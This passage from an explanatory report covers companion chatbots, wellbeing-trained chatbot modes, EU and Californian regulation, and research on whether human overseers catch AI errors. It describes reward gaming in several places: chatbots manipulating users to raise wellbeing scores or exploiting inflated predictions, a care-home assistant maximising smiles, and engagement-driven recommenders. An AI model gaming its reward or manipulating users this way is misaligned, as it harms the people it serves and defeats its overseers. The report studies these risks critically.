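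*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, followed 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 returned after about a year. At the follow-up, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Earlier chatbot use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. The researchers measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so the study cannot establish which came first. The loss of nearly two-thirds of the original group is also a concern.

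### Studies that found benefits

Some experiments have found benefits from AI companions. In a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas reports that talking to one relieved loneliness for a time, after single conversations and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In another study he cites, students who spent six weeks using an AI companion designed for wellness improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not have the app.

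In a less encouraging trial at the University of British Columbia, nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). De Freitas objects that these pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting might explain why texting another student helped more than the chatbot, but not why the chatbot helped no more than the journal.

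These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a warm chatbot lifted people's mood for a while but didn't improve their health over a month. The clearest exception is the six-week wellness study, whose chatbot was meant to improve wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, so their results provide little evidence about chatbots built for therapy.

### A mode trained on later outcomes

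Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary chatbot would remain available for tasks such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users could pick a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. Days or weeks later, developers would ask volunteers whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal.

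In one of their examples, a user keeps asking whether someone who sends mixed romantic signals is interested. The chatbot could answer "They're probably just busy", which is comforting and may well be true. Hearing this for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, but rating each reply on its own would not penalise the answer.

A score collected a month later could reflect the effect of the four weeks, but the developer then has to work out which of several hundred replies raised or lowered it. In potential-based shaping, a method Anderson and colleagues cite, a second model predicts the eventual outcome, and the developer can set each reply's reward to the change it makes in that prediction.

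Suppose the outcome is how clearly the user sees the situation after a month, scored from 0 to 10, and the first prediction is 5. A reassuring reply lowers the prediction to 4, and a reply that asks what the user would do if nothing changed raises it to 6. The user's actual score is 7. The three changes, −1, +2 and +1, add up to 2, the difference between the actual score and the first prediction.

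The sum stays the same even if a prediction along the way is wrong. If the predictor had wrongly predicted a 9 after the second reply, that reply would have earned 5 points, but the real score of 7 would then have taken 2 away. The chatbot gains nothing overall from inflating a prediction, provided the user answers the follow-up. If the user doesn't, the 9 is never corrected, and the chatbot keeps a total of 4 points that it did not deserve. A developer with few follow-up answers would therefore be training largely on another proxy.

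The final score also reflects everything else that happened that month. If one kind of reply raises it by 0.1 points on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 (both invented figures), a developer would need about 6,300 users in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large company could run tests that large for a few kinds of reply, but not for every choice a chatbot makes.

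Comparing whole versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, would be easier because nobody would have to work out how much each reply contributed to the result. But their health questionnaires did not distinguish warm versions from cold ones, so a developer who rewarded only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Regret and progress towards a particular goal may respond more to what a chatbot says, but Anderson and colleagues have not built or tested a system that uses these measures.

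A chatbot could also raise these scores in unwelcome ways. It could reduce regret by persuading people that their bad decisions were good ones, or increase progress by steering them towards easier goals. Hibbard acknowledged this error in 2012, when he realised that a machine rewarded for satisfaction would make people easier to satisfy. Researchers could instead ask a friend, or check whether the user has found a job or repaired a relationship. These checks would be harder to manipulate but more intrusive.

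### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that a mode trained for people's good would impose its makers' view of a good life, and that a coach's challenges could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode and could overrule it or switch it off. Each challenge would come with a short reason based on the user's own goals or the evidence. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check those too.

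This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, and the existing default is not neutral either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version of the model raised people's ratings of it as a friend by 14 points on a 100-point scale. It also made them slightly more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious. Companies already influence their users by choosing how warm a chatbot is, usually without saying what they are optimising. Anderson and colleagues would have them disclose what every mode optimises.

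The opt-in mode, however, could work well for its users and still miss many of the people who need it most. People who enjoy flattery have little reason to choose a coach, and those who do choose one can turn it off as soon as it tells them something unwelcome. Anderson and colleagues also propose that the mode watch for warning signs such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence, and respond by slowing down or suggesting outside support, but this would help only people who had already switched it on.

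Some developers might prefer to add a coach through written instructions, which would be quicker than changing the training. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a model trained for approval would keep drifting back to pleasing the user. The steering tests offer some evidence for this, since simulated users easily talked models out of an instructed style. A trained coach would be harder to talk out of coaching, so it would need a clearly labelled off switch to preserve the user's choice.

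## What the law asks of human overseers, and whether oversight works

Anderson and colleagues would let developers decide whether to offer a mode trained for wellbeing, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of some systems.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

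*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The table applies them to the care-home assistant that learned to maximise smiles.

| Overseers must be able to | In the care home |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results | Know that the camera counts smiles and cannot detect how a resident feels the next day |
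| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Keep questioning suggestions after weeks of sensible ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read "tablet game" as the activity expected to produce most smiles, which may not be the best one |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Take the resident for a walk instead |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Switch the assistant off |

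The list does not include changing the reward. A carer could replace the game with a walk every afternoon, but an assistant that did not learn from these corrections would suggest the game again the next day. As in the health trials, watching for malfunctions would not reveal a wrong reward. The Act partly covers this gap elsewhere by requiring providers to identify foreseeable risks to health before they sell a high-risk system.

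In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act's rule on automation bias. The rule requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the overseer's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the requirement to be difficult to enforce.

### Which wellbeing systems are high-risk

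Annex III lists high-risk uses of stand-alone AI systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. It also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, where the law allows them. Under Annex I, AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, is high-risk if those rules require an independent assessment.

The care-home assistant would probably be high-risk. The Act's preamble says that detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, is emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion, and the assistant's operator counts smiles because they are supposed to indicate happiness. A health app like the one in the cannabis trial could be high-risk if its maker sold it as a treatment and it needed an independent assessment as a medical device.

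Social media feeds and general-purpose chatbots are on neither list, although a chatbot can become high-risk if someone adapts it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to Facebook's ranking formula or to the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

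The oversight duty does not yet apply to any AI system. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### The bans on manipulation and on reading emotions at work

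The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and cover any AI system, including feeds and chatbots. One forbids subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

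The related ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a company could break it unintentionally, for example if its chatbot learns from ratings to encourage harmful urges in vulnerable users. But the ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility or loneliness. It would also be hard to prosecute a company over an ordinary feed that takes up an extra half-hour a day, because a regulator would have to show significant harm.

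The Act also bans using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The robot coach that earned reward for its users' facial expressions was tested in Britain, outside the EU. If a company sold the robot to employers in the EU, the ban would probably apply, because the robot uses camera images to estimate how pleasant an employee's feelings appear to be. The Act makes no exception for employees who consent.

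The company might have difficulty arguing that a wellbeing coach falls under the medical exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret that exception narrowly and do not extend it to general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. The Cambridge researchers also excluded volunteers who showed signs of more than mild anxiety or depression, which makes it harder to call the robot a treatment. A purely scientific study might be exempt, because the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for research.

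The company could comply by removing facial expression from the reward. The ban would then protect employees from having their faces analysed, but the robot would learn only from how long people talked, a measure of engagement that already dominated its reward.

### How the Digital Services Act treats addictive design

The EU regulates large feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, but it does not require a human overseer for each system. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and their safeguards must be effective (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

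The European Commission enforces these duties and challenged TikTok and Meta in 2026. The table draws on the Commission's February notice, its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026).

| Date | Service | Objection | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
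| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok | "For You" feed repeats harmful themes | Rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time |

All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it confirms the findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine for ByteDance at about $11 billion.

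The Commission has closed one earlier case, about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024. Removing a points scheme is much simpler than changing what a recommender learns from its users' behaviour.

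The November case comes closest to addressing the reward that the system optimises. Officials told Martin that they knew of no regulator that had taken such action before against an engagement-based recommender. They analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition. They found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed did not work, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

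TikTok had assessed the same risk itself. Isola points out that TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. These figures cannot show whether its main safeguard works, because that safeguard is meant to space out similar videos that the rules allow. TikTok also reported how many people used its tools for managing their feeds, but not what effect the tools had.

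The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tailor their systems to pass. This is a sensible protection against Goodhart's law, but it makes the Commission's work harder for outsiders to check. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta contestable, so the companies may have a serious defence in court.

Proper testing also raises an ethical problem, because it means withholding a safeguard from some users. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users. A 16-year-old in that group died by suicide after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but a platform that runs such a test needs a rule for ending it early.

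### Rules the EU has proposed

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It would also require providers of chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, these chatbots could not use what a child had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

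Roeingh sees a gap here because the relevant article does not expressly address training. A chatbot can learn an agreeable, human-like manner in training without anyone adding it as a feature. A provider would also have to predict dependence that may take months to develop. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, researchers could see how attachment changed only by questioning the same people repeatedly.

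In November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would make companies let consumers switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft also counts continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, which would make it easier to apply consumer law to tricks that keep people scrolling. But someone scrolling on impulse is unlikely to look for an off switch, so the Commission's demand that Meta turn these features off by default would reach more people. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents member states, has taken a position on the proposed Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

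### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, specifically regulates chatbots that people use for company. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

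An earlier version of the bill would have regulated engagement directly. According to a California Assembly committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Operators would also have had to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. Trade groups including TechNet opposed this version, and legislators removed both limits before the bill passed.

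Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and dropped the three-hourly reminder for adults, according to a California Legislature analysis. Some supporters withdrew their backing. The Decoder reports that legislators also dropped a requirement to track how often chatbots started conversations about suicide.

From July 2027, operators must report each year on their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and on how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will not show whether a chatbot was trained to keep people coming back. The California Legislature also gave people injured by a violation the right to sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a user who became dependent on a chatbot that complied with every notice and procedure would have no claim under this law.

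The dropped limit on engagement would have been hard to apply, because people also use a chatbot more when it becomes more helpful. A narrower rule could have required operators to disclose whether they train or select models to increase return visits. Operators know whether they do this, and an auditor could check.

### Lawsuits over engagement-driven design

American courts usually consider these systems only after someone claims to have been harmed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Thousands of people have brought similar claims, so the verdict may influence settlements, but it does not bind other juries.

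TikTok has since settled a case with Alabama, though EU officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

In the main early case about a companion chatbot, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

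Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

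The states could win by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety, in which case the court might never rule on whether the company should have trained or selected models using ratings and return visits. Even so, lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which may show what they optimised and who objected.

### Whether people correct algorithms

Rules like Article 14 assume that a person who can override a system will do so when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on this assumption and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that such policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight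 works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that case to public review.

Experiments on automation bias support much of his argument. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

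Professionals make similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
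| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time. Some of those scans may have been difficult even without a suggestion, so bias may not explain the whole drop.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, came closer to the situation Article 14 is meant to address. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination shows up mainly across many decisions, as the care-home assistant's fault does, so a person judging one recommendation at a time has little chance of noticing it.

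### When trained overseers do better

Defenders of oversight reply that many of these participants had little training, time or authority, and that the Act requires competent overseers. They can point to MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, but radiologists made the final decision. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, without a higher false-alarm rate.

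This is strong evidence that professionals and AI can work well together. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes, because a good system would improve results even if they rarely overruled it. Radiologists can also learn from their errors because biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show who had cancer, feedback that overseers of wellbeing systems lack.

Training alone may not be enough for people to catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of them. These doctors scored 73% on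 average, compared with 85% for the others. The experiment was small and used written cases, but the doctors clearly did not catch all the errors despite their training.

The overseer also needs knowledge that the system lacks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. A carer who has known a resident for years may well be better than a camera at judging what is good for that resident.

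That knowledge can fade if people stop using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI. Doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the introduction, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

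The design of the oversight tool also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make 199 people reason for themselves, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its oversight tools by staff satisfaction might choose less effective ones.

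Overseers need authority as much as judgement, as testers at OpenAI found when they were overruled. Time is a harder constraint. The Chinese short-video platform makes about 400 recommendations a day to each of more than 400 million users, or about 160 billion in total. Reviewing each one for a second would take over 5 million people working eight-hour days. Since people can't override enough individual recommendations to make a difference, they have to oversee the system's reward and its overall patterns of behaviour.

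### Testing the overseers

Regulators could require evidence that a particular group of overseers can oversee a system effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why such evidence is hard to get. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but not that they would notice a problem. Experiments can test that, but they are expensive, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system.

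A simple way to test overseers is to plant known errors and count how many they catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Narrowing the margin to about 10 points either way would take roughly 80 planted errors.

This works for breast scans, where the researchers know the right answer. It is harder for wellbeing, because an hour with a tablet may be good for one resident and bad for another. The care home could instead test whether its overseers notice a bad reward. It could simulate two assistants, one rewarded for smiles and the other for next-day wellbeing, and give overseers several weeks of records from each without saying which was which. If the records contained only suggestions and smile counts, the overseers would probably prefer the assistant rewarded for smiles. Adding next-day interviews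 would show whether they had lacked judgement or only information.
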